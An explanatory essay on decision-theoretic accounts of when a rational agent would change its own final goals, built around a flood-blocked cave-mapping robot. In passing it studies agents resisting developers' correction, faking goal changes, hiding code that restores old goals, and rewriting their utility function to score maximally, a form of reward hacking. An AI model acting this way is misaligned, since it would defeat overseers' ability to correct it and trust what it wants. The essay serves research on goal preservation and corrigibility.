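# When a Rational Agent Would Change Its Own Goals Because They Have Become Too Costly to Pursue

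## What it means for an agent to change its own goals

Goal modification is an agent's deliberate change to one of its own final goals, the things it pursues for their own sake. The agent may drop the goal, weaken it or replace it. People seem to do something like this slowly, and often without noticing. A computer program that can edit its own code could do it in a single step. Much of the precise work on the question comes from artificial intelligence research and related philosophy. The standard view in those fields, called goal preservation, is that a rational agent will tend to keep its final goals because keeping them helps to achieve them. That view is harder to defend when a goal has become ruinous to pursue.

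Suppose a surveying robot has goal A, which is to make a complete map of the caves under a mountain. It wants the map for its own sake, but it also cares somewhat about its energy and equipment, which it could put to other uses. Partway through the survey, a flood fills the lower caves, and the energy and equipment needed to finish the map rise from 10 units to 60. The robot can use 5 units to rewrite the part of its program that holds the goal, replacing A with goal B, a map of the footpaths on the surface, which would take 8 units to finish. Would a rational robot make this change?

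The pursuit cost, d, is the cost to the agent of continuing to pursue its present goal, including the cost of overcoming the obstacle. The switching cost, k, is the cost to the agent of changing that goal. The flood has raised d from 10 to 60 and left k at 5.

### The basic terms

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the standard distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent values a final goal (often called a "terminal goal") for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only as a means to a final one. The robot's final goal is the cave map, and keeping the pumps running is an instrumental goal that it would not have if the caves were dry.

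A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how much the agent wants it. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) writes this as $u: S \to \mathbb{R}$, a function from the set S of possible states of the world to the real numbers. The paper assumes that a rational agent who is unsure what will happen picks the action with the highest expected value of u. A state includes everything the agent cares about. The robot gives a higher number to a finished cave map with its equipment intact than to the same map with the equipment at the bottom of a flooded shaft.

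An agent that cared only about the cave map would not mind spending 60 units instead of 10, unless the extra 50 could have made the map better or more likely to be completed. Something is a cost only relative to some goal. For this example, we therefore have to assume that the robot cares at least a little about something besides A. We also have to measure both costs on the same scale as the utility function, so that the robot would give up 5 points of utility to avoid a cost of 5.

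Instrumental rationality means taking suitable means to the goals one has, without judging the goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) calls this means-rationality and distinguishes it from ends-rationality, which concerns the choice of the ends themselves. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes instrumental rationality as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. To show how little it demands, he borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. His planning could still be flawless, and Bostrom takes no stand on whether he is irrational in some fuller sense. Similarly, according to the *Instrumental Rationality* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia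 of Philosophy, what a person has reason to do can be expected to differ somewhat from what it would be rationally coherent for that person to do. So whether a rational robot would give up the caves does not depend on the merits of cave maps.

The switching cost includes the resources and time the robot spends writing and testing the new goal, including the time it stands idle. It also includes lost progress, but only where switching destroys that progress, as when the robot must erase half a cave map to free memory or remove its crawling gear to walk the paths. Energy already spent on the caves is gone whether or not the robot switches, so it counts toward neither the cost of switching nor the cost of keeping the current goal.

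The robot may also make a mistake in the rewrite and end up wanting neither map. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses agents with two different defects. If an agent sometimes chooses a worse action than the best available, its alignment with the intended goals can deteriorate exponentially through self-modification. This does not happen to an agent whose only defect is inaccurate knowledge. For a robot of the first kind, k should include the harm that later rewrites may do once the first has gone slightly wrong, and that harm could easily be the largest part of k.

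### Five changes that look alike

Suppose an observer sees the robot turn away from the flooded galleries. A change of final goal is only one of several different things that could have happened inside it.

The robot may have kept its goal and found another route to it, such as drilling a dry shaft from above or sending in a small submersible. The pursuit cost d is the cost of the lowest-cost route still available, so if the shaft brings the cost of finishing down to 20, d was never 60.

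The agent may instead have dropped an instrumental goal. Bostrom notes that the argument for goal preservation applies only to final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. In *Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance formalize how a subgoal depends on its parent goal. In their example, an agent wants to always be rich, adopts working hard as a means to being rich, and then adopts being energetic as a means to working hard. They store each subgoal together with its parent, so the entry for working hard is "be rich and work hard". Dropping a goal deletes every entry that implies it. When the agent drops working hard, it also drops being energetic, but it still wants to be rich. Likewise, the robot that scraps its pumps no longer needs fuel for them but still wants the caves.

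A third possibility is that the robot has shelved A until conditions improve. The same two computer scientists, Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, worked out how this can go. Their agent keeps a ranked list of everything it would like, with no ties and no requirement that the items fit together. At every step it works out afresh which of them to pursue. It begins with all the futures that are possible as far as it knows, keeps those in which the top goal comes true, and moves down the list. If $F_{n-1}$ is the set of futures left after the goals above rank n, and $G_n$ is the set of possible futures in which goal n comes true, then

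$$F_n = F_{n-1} \cap G_n \ \text{ if this set is non-empty, and otherwise } F_n = F_{n-1}.$$

In the "otherwise" case, the goal has become impossible or conflicts with something higher on the list. The agent skips the goal, which becomes inactive but stays on the list.

Their example agent wants, in this order, always to be rich, at some point to get a doctorate, and always to be happy. She knows that the doctorate is incompatible with both of the others, so she pursues riches and happiness. Then she goes bankrupt, which makes riches impossible. The doctorate becomes active and replaces happiness, which ranks below it. Everything she is actively pursuing has changed, even though her list of goals is the same. If riches had been impossible from the start, she would have pursued the doctorate from the start.

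This account handles shelving well, but it leaves out cost. If the survey of a cave turns out to take 60 units instead of 10, a robot built on this logic carries on, because it can still map the cave. Its designer could add a higher-ranked goal, such as "never use more than 50 units on one survey". The goal of mapping the cave would then become inactive at 60 units and active again at 40, but only because the designer set that threshold by hand. Khan and Lespérance also include an action that drops a goal permanently. Its only precondition is that the agent has the goal, so the agent can drop any goal at any time, but nothing in the logic gives it a reason to.

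Khan and Lespérance's agent reconsiders all its options at every step, which they concede could be called a waste of resources. They contrast it with the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention, in which agents do not reconsider everything all the time, because reasoning takes effort. This bears on k, because a real robot would use resources just to consider whether to switch, even if it then decided against it.

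The robot may instead have had the goal "map the caves, or the footpaths if the caves are impossible" from the start. It can then move to the footpaths when the flood comes without changing its goal. Khan and Lespérance describe a similar case, in which the goal of achieving one thing or another becomes the goal of achieving the second once the first is impossible. The wording of such goals matters, because a robot with the plain goal "caves or footpaths" could have taken the easy option on the first morning. If the goal allows footpaths only when the caves are impossible, the robot must keep to the caves even when a flood makes them harder, but still possible, to map.

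What remains is the replacement of a final goal. The robot wanted the caves, pays its 5 units, and afterwards wants the footpaths.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine that the water drains overnight, so that finishing the cave map costs 10 units, as it did before the flood.

| What happened inside the robot | What it maps once the caves are dry |
|---|---|
| It found another route to A | The caves |
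| It dropped an instrumental goal, such as running the pumps | The caves, without the pumps |
| It shelved A | The caves |
| It followed "A, or B if A is impossible" | The caves, which turn out to be possible after all |
| It replaced A with B | The footpaths |

The test compares the robot's utility functions before and after the flood. At both times, the robot is offered a choice between a finished cave map and a finished footpath map, both free. If its preference has flipped, and nothing it has learned about the maps explains the flip, its final goal has changed.

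The test is harder to apply to people. Bostrom points out that people often do not know precisely what their final goals are, so what looks like a new goal may be a new belief about an old one. He does think people's final goals sometimes change. For example, someone deciding to have a child may expect to come to value the child for its own sake, even if they do not especially like children at the time. But he also offers other readings of this case, such as that the person already had a final goal of becoming someone who cares about another person in that way.

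### Goal change in planning programs

Researchers in goal reasoning, a branch of AI planning, already build programs that manage their own goals rather than just taking them from a user. Such a program can formulate a new goal, select one from those waiting, monitor whether a goal is still worth having, delegate it to another agent, or change it. It may change a goal by making it less specific, lowering its target on some scale, or dropping it entirely.

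In a simple example, a program builds towers of blocks. It earns a point for each block in a tower and an extra point for each pair of blocks it joins with mortar. Its goal is a mortared tower. When mortar runs short, a program that keeps that goal cannot find a plan and earns nothing, while one that generalizes "mortared tower" to "tower" still earns the points for the blocks.

This is useful engineering, but it probably doesn't show a final goal changing. The points stay fixed throughout, and they are the standard for judging that the program did well to aim lower. If the points stand for what the program is ultimately after, the mortared tower was only a means to them, and giving it up was a change of means, like scrapping the pumps. The case of the robot in the flooded cave is hard because the robot has no such standard by which to judge A.

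### Was a changeable goal ever final?

Some people argue that the hard case cannot arise, because a utility function is supposed to capture everything an agent wants. If an agent wants to get rid of A, it must want something else more, and a correct description would have included that in the function from the start. On this view, the robot that gives up 5 units to stop wanting the caves had, all along, a goal more like "the caves, unless they take too many resources, and then the footpaths", so what looks like replacement is only fallback.

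The argument is right that if the robot switches according to a fixed rule, an observer who knows the rule can always write it into the goal. But it also infers, wrongly, that an agent that wants to change its utility function does not want what that function ranks highly. Bostrom gives the example of storage costs. Part of an agent's utility function may take a lot of resources to store and be very unlikely ever to affect a decision, in which case the function itself gives the agent a reason to delete that part. An agent might also adopt keeping promises as a new final goal, in a way that others can verify, because nobody will trade with it otherwise. In both cases, the agent's present function assigns high utility to a future in which the agent has a different one. This is no more contradictory than a person wanting to become more compassionate.

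One could also posit a higher utility function that ranks the agent's possible goal functions. This explains how an agent could want to change its goals, but we can then ask whether the agent would ever change the higher function, or any function above that.

It also matters how we define a "final" or "terminal" goal. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one commenter wanted to reserve "terminal goal" for things an agent cares about as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, which includes resisting any attempt to change the concern. Rhys Southan, who co-wrote the paper, preferred to count any goal the agent pursues for its own sake, and he doubted that being terminal is by itself a reason to protect a goal. The broader definition is better here because the narrow one settles in advance the question that the robot's case was supposed to test. If agents defend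 their final goals by definition, no agent would ever willingly change one, however costly it became to pursue.

Even if one accepts the objection, the robot still has an entry in its memory that directs it to map caves, and it can still overwrite that entry. Whether it would do so still depends on d. "Goal A" then means the goal the robot currently acts on, and the question becomes what the larger, unchanging rule requires when mapping the caves costs 60. The arithmetic stays the same, but one can no longer claim that the robot's deepest wants have changed.

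### By which goals?

Towards the end of the same discussion, the commenter distinguished two things that people tend to conflate when they use the word "goal". One is the object of the goal, such as a cave map, and the other is the rule by which the agent evaluates a future in which its goals may differ. Let $V_t$ be the agent's values at time t, $t_0$ the present, and $s_t$ the state of the world at t. One agent acts to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)$, and another the expected value of $\sum_t V_t(s_t)$. Both may want a cave map equally today, but the first evaluates every future moment by its present values, while the second evaluates each moment by the values it will have then.

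Each of them can now consider the future in which the robot gives up its 5 units and happily maps footpaths. By the robot's current values, that future lacks a finished cave map and its later satisfaction does not make up for that, but by the values it will have, the survey is a success. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) raises the possibility that highly intelligent systems will change their goals to "something more easily achievable". It concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

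Under the present-goal standard, a change of goal is judged by the goals the agent has before the change. Under the later-goal standard, it is judged by how well the agent's new goals will be satisfied. A mixed standard takes a weighted average of the two. The flood, the 60 units and the 5 don't determine which standard the robot should use, so someone has to choose one before anyone can work out how costly the caves must become for a rational robot to give them up.

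## Judging the change by the agent's present goals

The best-known argument about changing goals uses the present-goal standard. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the argument in 2008, and Bostrom gave a shorter version in 2012. For the robot in the flooded caves, the argument goes like this.

1. The robot chooses between actions by working out how well each would serve the goals it has now.
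2. Rewriting goal A is one of those actions, so the robot judges it in the same way.
3. What the robot does tomorrow depends on the goal it has tomorrow. With A it will work on the cave map, and with B it will map the footpaths.
4. A finished cave map is therefore more likely if the robot keeps A.
5. So the robot has a reason today to keep A, and to stop anyone else from changing it.

An agent that is considering a change of goals judges the change by the goals it has now. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström, illustrates this with an AI system that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks. The system hasn't switched yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and switching would probably lead to fewer.

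The argument doesn't assume that the robot is attached to its goals. Omohundro calls the tendency to protect them a "drive", but Bostrom thinks the word is misleading. Most people file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. He also thinks that keeping one's goals is in a sense more basic than staying alive. A program that can copy itself exactly need not preserve any one copy. Similarly, the robot could let itself rust at the bottom of a shaft if a twin with goal A took over the survey.

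The argument establishes a reason that other reasons could outweigh. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation at all. Step 4 also assumes that the robot's goal affects the cave map only through the robot's actions.

### The formal version

Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into a set of theorems. Their agent acts in steps. At step t it does something in the world, $\check{a}_t$, and in the same move it names the utility function that it will use at the next step:

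$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\, u_{t+1}).$$

The agent keeps its goal by naming the same function again. The environment then responds with an observation, and the next step begins. Utilities run from 0 to 1 and depend on the history of actions and observations. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent can make any modification at any time, which is more freedom than a real machine would have, so if it leaves its goals alone, an agent with less freedom should too.

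The paper compares three ways for such an agent to value its future. In the table, $h_k$ is the history up to step k, excluding any self-modifications. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ is the expectation of an agent that predicts its future as if it will keep choosing the way it does now, whatever it rewrites. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ is the expectation of an agent that knows it will choose differently after rewriting itself.

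| Agent | Value of an action at step t | Given the chance to rewrite its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$ | It makes them trivially easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\right]$ | It is indifferent |
| Realistic | $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\left[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_t(h_k)\right]$ | It makes only harmless changes |

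The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface, receives a reward for its play, and finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. It types in one that always returns 1. The theorem shows that no policy can beat this, because every later step then scores the maximum, and the total is $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. With γ at 0.9, the total is 10, however badly the agent plays. This holds even if the agent foresees how the change will affect its behaviour, so better foresight would not fix the problem, which comes from using the later-goal standard. Reward hacking, in which an agent finds an easy way to a high score, is closely related.

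The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't account for how a rewrite will affect its later actions. It therefore gives the same score to two policies that differ only in what they rewrite. Because it is indifferent to changing its goals, it could damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent is the one Omohundro had in mind. It foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present utility function. Suppose it starts with a policy $\pi_1$ that is optimal by this measure. The theorem says that whatever policy $\pi_t$ it has rewritten itself into by step t, the action that policy picks is as good, by the original utility function, as the one $\pi_1$ would have picked:

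$$Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\text{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)).$$

Here h is the history so far, and $Q_1^{\text{re}}$ is the realistic value of taking an action after that history. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent hands over to a successor that would act worse after even one possible observation. The agent assigns every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the successor's expected score is lower than the original policy's. But the agent could have kept the original policy, so handing over was not optimal. A realistic chess player does not use the bug, because a future self content with any position would lose games.

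The theorem allows changes that make no difference to how well the agent acts. It also covers only the situations the agent reaches, so the agent may have altered what it would do in situations that never arise. Still, it is stronger than an earlier result by Bill Hibbard (2012) because it covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this result also holds for the ignorant agent, which can still wreck itself.

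The switching cost k is zero in the model. Modification takes no extra time, because the agent names its new utility function in the same move in which it acts, and the act itself doesn't reduce utility, because the utility functions ignore modifications. The realistic agent therefore refuses harmful changes even when k is zero, and a positive k would give it one more reason to refuse. A positive k, such as 5 units, would also break ties by stopping the agent from making pointless changes that it might make if k were zero.

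Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's observations depend on its actions in the world and never on its self-modifications. They describe this assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But it means that nobody in the model can look inside the agent, see what it wants, and treat it differently as a result, which excludes many of the cases in which changing a goal would benefit the agent.

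### What the flood changes

Suppose the finished cave map is worth 40 points to the robot and a footpath map is worth nothing. Before the flood, finishing the cave map would have scored 40 − 10 = 30. With the lower caves under water, the robot's main options score as follows.

| What the robot does | Score by its present goals |
|---|---|
| Finishes the cave map | 40 − 60 = −20 |
| Stops | 0 |
| Keeps A but maps the footpaths | −8 |
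| Replaces A with B and maps the footpaths | −8 − 5 = −13 |

The robot should stop pursuing the cave map, though it still wants the map and would take one if somebody handed it over. If the flood gets worse and finishing costs 600 units, the first score drops to −560 and the other three don't change. Greater difficulty makes the goal less worth pursuing, but it doesn't give the robot any more reason to change the goal.

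Suppose instead that the robot likes maps in general, so a footpath map is worth 12 points under its present goals, A. Mapping the footpaths then scores 4 if the robot keeps A and −1 if it switches to B first. It should therefore map the footpaths while still preferring the caves. Switching first always lowers the score by the switching cost, whatever the footpath map is worth.

The agent could also map only the galleries above the water. This might take 4 units and be worth 15 points, which would be better than any other option so far.

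Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote about a narrower case. Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world, including what similar agents will choose. Such an agent might adopt the goal of helping agents like itself, because this would be evidence that they had adopted the goal of helping it. But Bostrom notes that the agent could get an equivalent result by acting at every moment as if it had the goal of helping them.

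The same reasoning applies much more widely, because an unchanged agent can usually carry out any plan that a changed one would. Let $U$ be the expected value of an outcome by the agent's present goals, before it pays for any change, and let p be the plan that the agent would follow after changing. The change can pay only if

$$U(\text{changed, following } p) - k \;>\; U(\text{unchanged, following } p).$$

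If the outcome depends only on the plan, the two values of $U$ are equal, and the inequality fails even when k is zero. So changing goals is worthwhile only if having the new goals achieves more, by the agent's present goals, than following the same plan without them. Even then, the change may not be worthwhile, because the unchanged agent might have a better plan than p.

An agent that keeps its goal can also resume pursuing it later. If the water drains away, the unchanged robot can finish the caves for 10 units and gain 30 points, while the changed robot continues along the footpaths. If the chance of that is one in ten, switching loses another 3 points in expectation, on top of the 5 units it takes.

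### When others can see what the agent wants

Suppose a village owns a dry shaft to the lower caves, and finishing the map by this route would take only 20 units. The villagers drink from springs fed by the caves, and they worry that the robot will pollute the water once it is out of sight. They will open the shaft only to a robot that cares about clean springs for their own sake, and their engineer can check this by reading its program. A promise to be careful would not persuade them, because they know the robot would break it if that helped with the map.

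In this case the obstacle should lead the robot to change its goals. The robot loses 5 units by adding clean springs to the things it wants for their own sake, then goes down the shaft and finishes the map. Its score is 40 − 20 − 5 = 15, minus whatever the survey loses because the robot now cares about the springs. Without the change, the best score in the table was 0.

Miller and colleagues study cases of this kind and propose that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects to be better off as judged by its current one. They think an agent will usually meet this condition only if it cares how others treat it and those others can see at least part of its utility function.

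In one example, an agent wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward if she is. Both would benefit from this deal. But once Alice has been nice, the agent has nothing to gain from giving her the reward. She can see this in advance, so she is mean. If the agent visibly rewrites itself to hate breaking its word, she can trust the promise. Threats can work the same way. Omohundro suggested that an agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, and show this to potential attackers. An agent might also rewrite itself to find any share below 80 dollars of a 100-dollar prize unbearable. The other side will then probably let it have the 80, but if both sides have rewritten themselves this way, they get nothing.

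An agent that is much more powerful than everything around it gains little by changing its own goals. Miller and colleagues expect some change when a few other agents are strong enough to matter. When many equally matched agents compete for scarce resources, do not coordinate, and die if they fall slightly behind, they expect survivors to give up almost all of their original goals in exchange for better treatment. Even this can be the better choice by the agent's present goals. If it wants paperclips, it will probably make more of them by surviving with a little concern for paperclips than by dying.

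Faking the change would serve the agent's present goals even better, because an agent that really came to care about keeping promises would sometimes keep one at the expense of those goals. The robot has to change for real because the village engineer can read its program. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake, since an agent might hide some code that later restores its old goals. The changed agent would not want them restored, so it would spend resources looking for that code. Its partners' suspicion and the resources spent on the search make the change less valuable in the first place.

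A good reputation could sometimes achieve the same thing without the agent changing its goals. But an agent that can regain trust by rewriting itself loses less by breaking a promise, so others have less reason to rely on its reputation.

Becoming unable to lie can also leave an agent worse off. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and raids the surrounding fields. If the agent cannot lie, it announces when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak and destroys it. If the agent loses 10 points in a raid and 100 when the castle is destroyed, being unable to lie raises its average loss from 10 points to 50.

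An agent that changes its goals more than once can also end up opposing its original goal, even if it judges each change by the goals it has at the time. Suppose a system that wants paperclips allies with one that wants thumbtacks, and both rewrite themselves to value the two equally. They then meet a third system, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peacetime are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so both agree. The first system now wants to get rid of paperclips. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could have protected itself during the first change by adding a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But its partners might then trust it less if the protection made its new concern for thumbtacks easy to erase.

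### A bargain with a stronger rival

In a related thought experiment, a system whose only goal is to make green paperclips meets a more powerful one whose only goal is to make blue ones. The blue maker could rewrite the green maker by force, but that would take a lot of resources, so it asks the green maker to rewrite itself.

By the present-goal standard, the green maker should count green paperclips. If it will end up making blue ones whatever it does, it gains nothing by agreeing, and any resources it would use up in switching are a reason to refuse. The blue maker therefore has to offer something in return. Suppose the blue maker would use up 1,000 tonnes of steel by resorting to force, and the green maker would use up 50 tonnes in rewriting itself, which it could otherwise turn into green paperclips before the attack. Both would then be better off by their present goals if the blue maker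 provided between 50 and 1,000 tonnes of green paperclips in exchange for the switch.

The blue maker is bargaining for a real change of goal, because a green maker that merely produced blue paperclips under threat would go back to green as soon as it could. The blue maker also has to deliver its side of the deal before the change is complete, since after that neither maker wants green paperclips or has any reason to honour the rest of the deal. The green maker might agree without getting anything in return if it most valued having its goals satisfied, whatever they were, but then it would be using the later-goal standard.

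### Motivation and storage

People may have a reason to change their goals that an ideally rational agent lacks. A caver who wants a map of the flooded galleries but hates diving will probably practise less than she should. If she came to enjoy diving for its own sake, she would practise more and be more likely to finish the map. One risk is that if the caves drain, she will still want to dive, and diving will compete with the map for her weekends. An ideally rational agent already puts as much effort into a means as the end justifies, so it gains nothing by turning the means into an end.

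Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals. One is the kind of signalling that opened the shaft. In another, other agents have preferences about what the agent wants, and it changes its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. In a third, the agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be more compassionate.

The remaining exception is storage cost, and it is the only one on the list that difficulty alone can bring about. Suppose that keeping a goal in memory costs s, that the chance of the goal ever affecting a decision again is q, and that acting on it would then be worth g. The agent should delete the goal when

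$$s > qg + k.$$

A bad enough flood reduces q, because once finishing the caves takes more points than the map is worth, goal A affects what the robot does only if the water drains. If there is a one in a hundred chance of that happening, and the robot would then gain 30 points, keeping A is worth 0.3 points. Deleting A takes 5 points, so the robot should delete it only if storing it would take more than 5.3. This is unlikely for a few lines of code. It is more plausible if "storage" includes the effort of thinking about the caves every morning, but then the robot could decide to check them once a year instead. Even if the robot did delete A, this reasoning would not lead it to adopt B.

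Miller and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. A proof either way makes half of the agent's goal irrelevant, but the agent's only reason to delete that half would be to save memory.

### A test for goals that reward their own alteration

Goal preservation can be a problem for an agent's developers, because a realistic agent will resist correction if they specify its utility function wrongly. Everitt and colleagues add that if an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns, the agent may want to rewrite itself to stop learning. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) looks for goals that let developers make such corrections. An agent with such a goal should not rewrite it on its own initiative, so the paper also defines what it means for a goal to encourage such rewriting.

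Write $s'_{G'}$ for a state in which the agent has ended up with a changed goal $G'$, and $s'_G$ for the same state with the original goal $G$ intact. R is the immediate reward and $V_G$ the expected future reward, both measured by G. The goal G "incentivizes goal tampering" if, for some state $s_G$,

$$\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_G,a,s'_{G'})+\gamma V_G(s'_{G'})\big] \neq \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{R(s_G,a,s'_{G'})+\gamma V_G(s'_{G'}),\; R(s_G,a,s'_G)+\gamma V_G(s'_G)\}\big].$$

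The left-hand side is the set of actions that are best by G. The right-hand side is the set that would be best if the agent got no credit for any advantage of having a different goal. If the two sets differ, the agent was getting credit under G for changing its goal.

The robot's goals meet this condition when the village is there. After the rewrite, the robot can finish the map, which is worth 40 − 20 = 20 points. In the same state with its original goals, it would find the shaft closed and score 0. Once the test removes that advantage, rewriting only uses up 5 units, so stopping becomes the best option. If there is only the flood, the condition fails. A robot that had switched to B would use 8 units on footpaths, while one that still had A would use none, so there is no advantage to remove.

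The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an odder case in *Instrumental Convergence?*. An agent called Sia has two buttons and wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing it changes her so that she wants only to press the right one, and pressing the right one changes her back. Over ten turns, she can press the left button five times if she lets her goals change, but never if she protects her original goal by pressing nothing. Gallow concludes that changing her goals is the best means to achieving them. By Hudson's definition, however, this is not goal tampering. If Sia could press the left button without changing her goal, she would press it ten times instead of five. The change is a side effect that she accepts because she can't press the button without it.

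To compare how well different goals perform, Hudson often assumes that an action leads to the same outcomes whatever the agent's goal. The earlier theorems relied on a similar assumption, that no one can look inside the agent, which does not hold in the village. When outcomes do depend on the agent's goal, Hudson notes, a goal may not be optimal by its own values, so an agent could achieve more of what it wants by wanting something else. This could happen if people cooperate more readily with agents that accept correction, as Hudson thinks they probably will.

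### How often an agent would keep its desires

These cases show that a rational agent will sometimes change its goals, but not how often. To address this, Gallow supposes that we know nothing about what Sia wants. We give each way the world could turn out a number for how much she desires it, and treat those numbers as random and independent, with the same average and no skew towards high or low values.

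In the simplest case, Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that she will choose a. Suppose first that she cares only about which of the two she gets. Half the time she already prefers a, so changing her desires makes no difference. When she prefers b instead, keeping her desires is better, because changing them would lead her to choose a.

If she also cares about her desires themselves, changing them gives her "changed, with a", while keeping them gives her the better of "unchanged, with a" and "unchanged, with b". Gallow shows that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If the values she places on these three outcomes come from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that she keeps her desires is two in three. With nine options instead of two, the probability would be nine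 in ten.

Gallow expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions, but doesn't claim that it operates in all of them, and makes no assumption about which decisions Sia is likely to face. The result also doesn't mean that she would protect her desires no matter what it took. Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. For example, someone might benefit from being a billionaire but have better things to do than try to become one. Similarly, the robot would be foolish to spend 30 units guarding A against a small risk of corruption.

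The same calculation can include an obstacle that puts b out of reach. Sia then gets a whether or not she changes her desires, and the chance that she keeps them falls from two in three to one in two. The obstacle removes her reason to keep them but doesn't give her a reason to change them, so she is indifferent if she doesn't care about her desires for their own sake. Even a tiny disadvantage to changing them would then make her keep them.

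## Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Suppose the robot changes its goal on a dry morning, when it could have finished mapping the caves for 10 units. By its present goals, finishing the cave map would score 30, while replacing A with B and mapping the footpaths scores −13. The robot gives up 43 points and gets nothing it wanted in return. If a rational agent always takes the highest-scoring option, this is irrational. But many philosophers use a narrower rule, under which an agent is instrumentally irrational only when it fails to take a means that one of its goals requires, and it is less obvious that the robot has broken that rule.

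The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025) that an agent can give up any goal without being instrumentally irrational. Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. But he and his co-authors deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, the robot can change its goal without being instrumentally irrational, whether or not the caves have flooded.

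### Rules about means and rules about ends

The argument relies on the distinction between taking suitable means to one's ends (means-rationality) and choosing those ends for good reasons (ends-rationality). A caver who sets out to map a gallery and knowingly leaves her only lamp at home is means-irrational. If she gives up on mapping it because she now thinks nobody needs the map, she is using ends-rationality.

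Southan, Ward and Semler set ends-rationality aside because the usual argument for goal preservation can't rely on it. That argument is usually made alongside Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. If intelligent agents had to have good reasons for their ends, many goals would be closed to them. Southan adds that it is trivial to show that an ends-rational agent might change its goals. For example, someone whose final goal is to have consistent values might decide that consistency doesn't matter in itself.

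Ends-rationality can also favour keeping a goal. A person who believes murder is wrong has a reason to refuse a pill that would turn him into a murderer. Someone whose goal makes her life go better has a reason to keep it. But these reasons come from the wrongness of murder and from the person's well-being. An agent with no moral beliefs and no well-being would have neither reason, and the usual argument for goal preservation is supposed to apply to that agent too.

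Lee (2025) describes someone who intends to visit Venice, believes that he must buy a ticket to get there, and doesn't intend to buy one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers largely agree that such a person violates some requirement, but disagree about which one. The entry describes the fault as a combination of three things at the same time: the agent intends an end, believes it will achieve that end only if it intends a certain means at that time, and does not intend that means.

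The rule applies only when the means is necessary, so a traveller to Alaska who refuses to fly is not incoherent if she could go by sea. The agent must also need to intend the means now. A new doctoral student knows she will eventually have to submit the final paperwork, but she need not intend to do so today if she can trust herself to intend it when the time comes. With these restrictions, according to the entry, people may only rarely be able to break the rule.

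### The timing argument

The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has, and makes no demands on behalf of goals it doesn't have.
2. Up to the moment of the change, the agent has goal A and has not failed to take any means that A requires.
3. After the change, A is no longer the agent's goal, so the agent is not required to do anything for A's sake.
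4. Every moment falls either before the change or after it.
5. So there is no moment at which the agent, by changing its goal, fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

In one of the paper's examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she reconsiders this goal and abandons it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, so she didn't fail at the goal while she had it. By Tuesday she no longer had it, so declining was not a failure either.

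The argument covers only deliberate changes that the agent is able to make. If a programmer locks the robot's goal so that it can't be edited, the robot will keep it whether or not that is rational.

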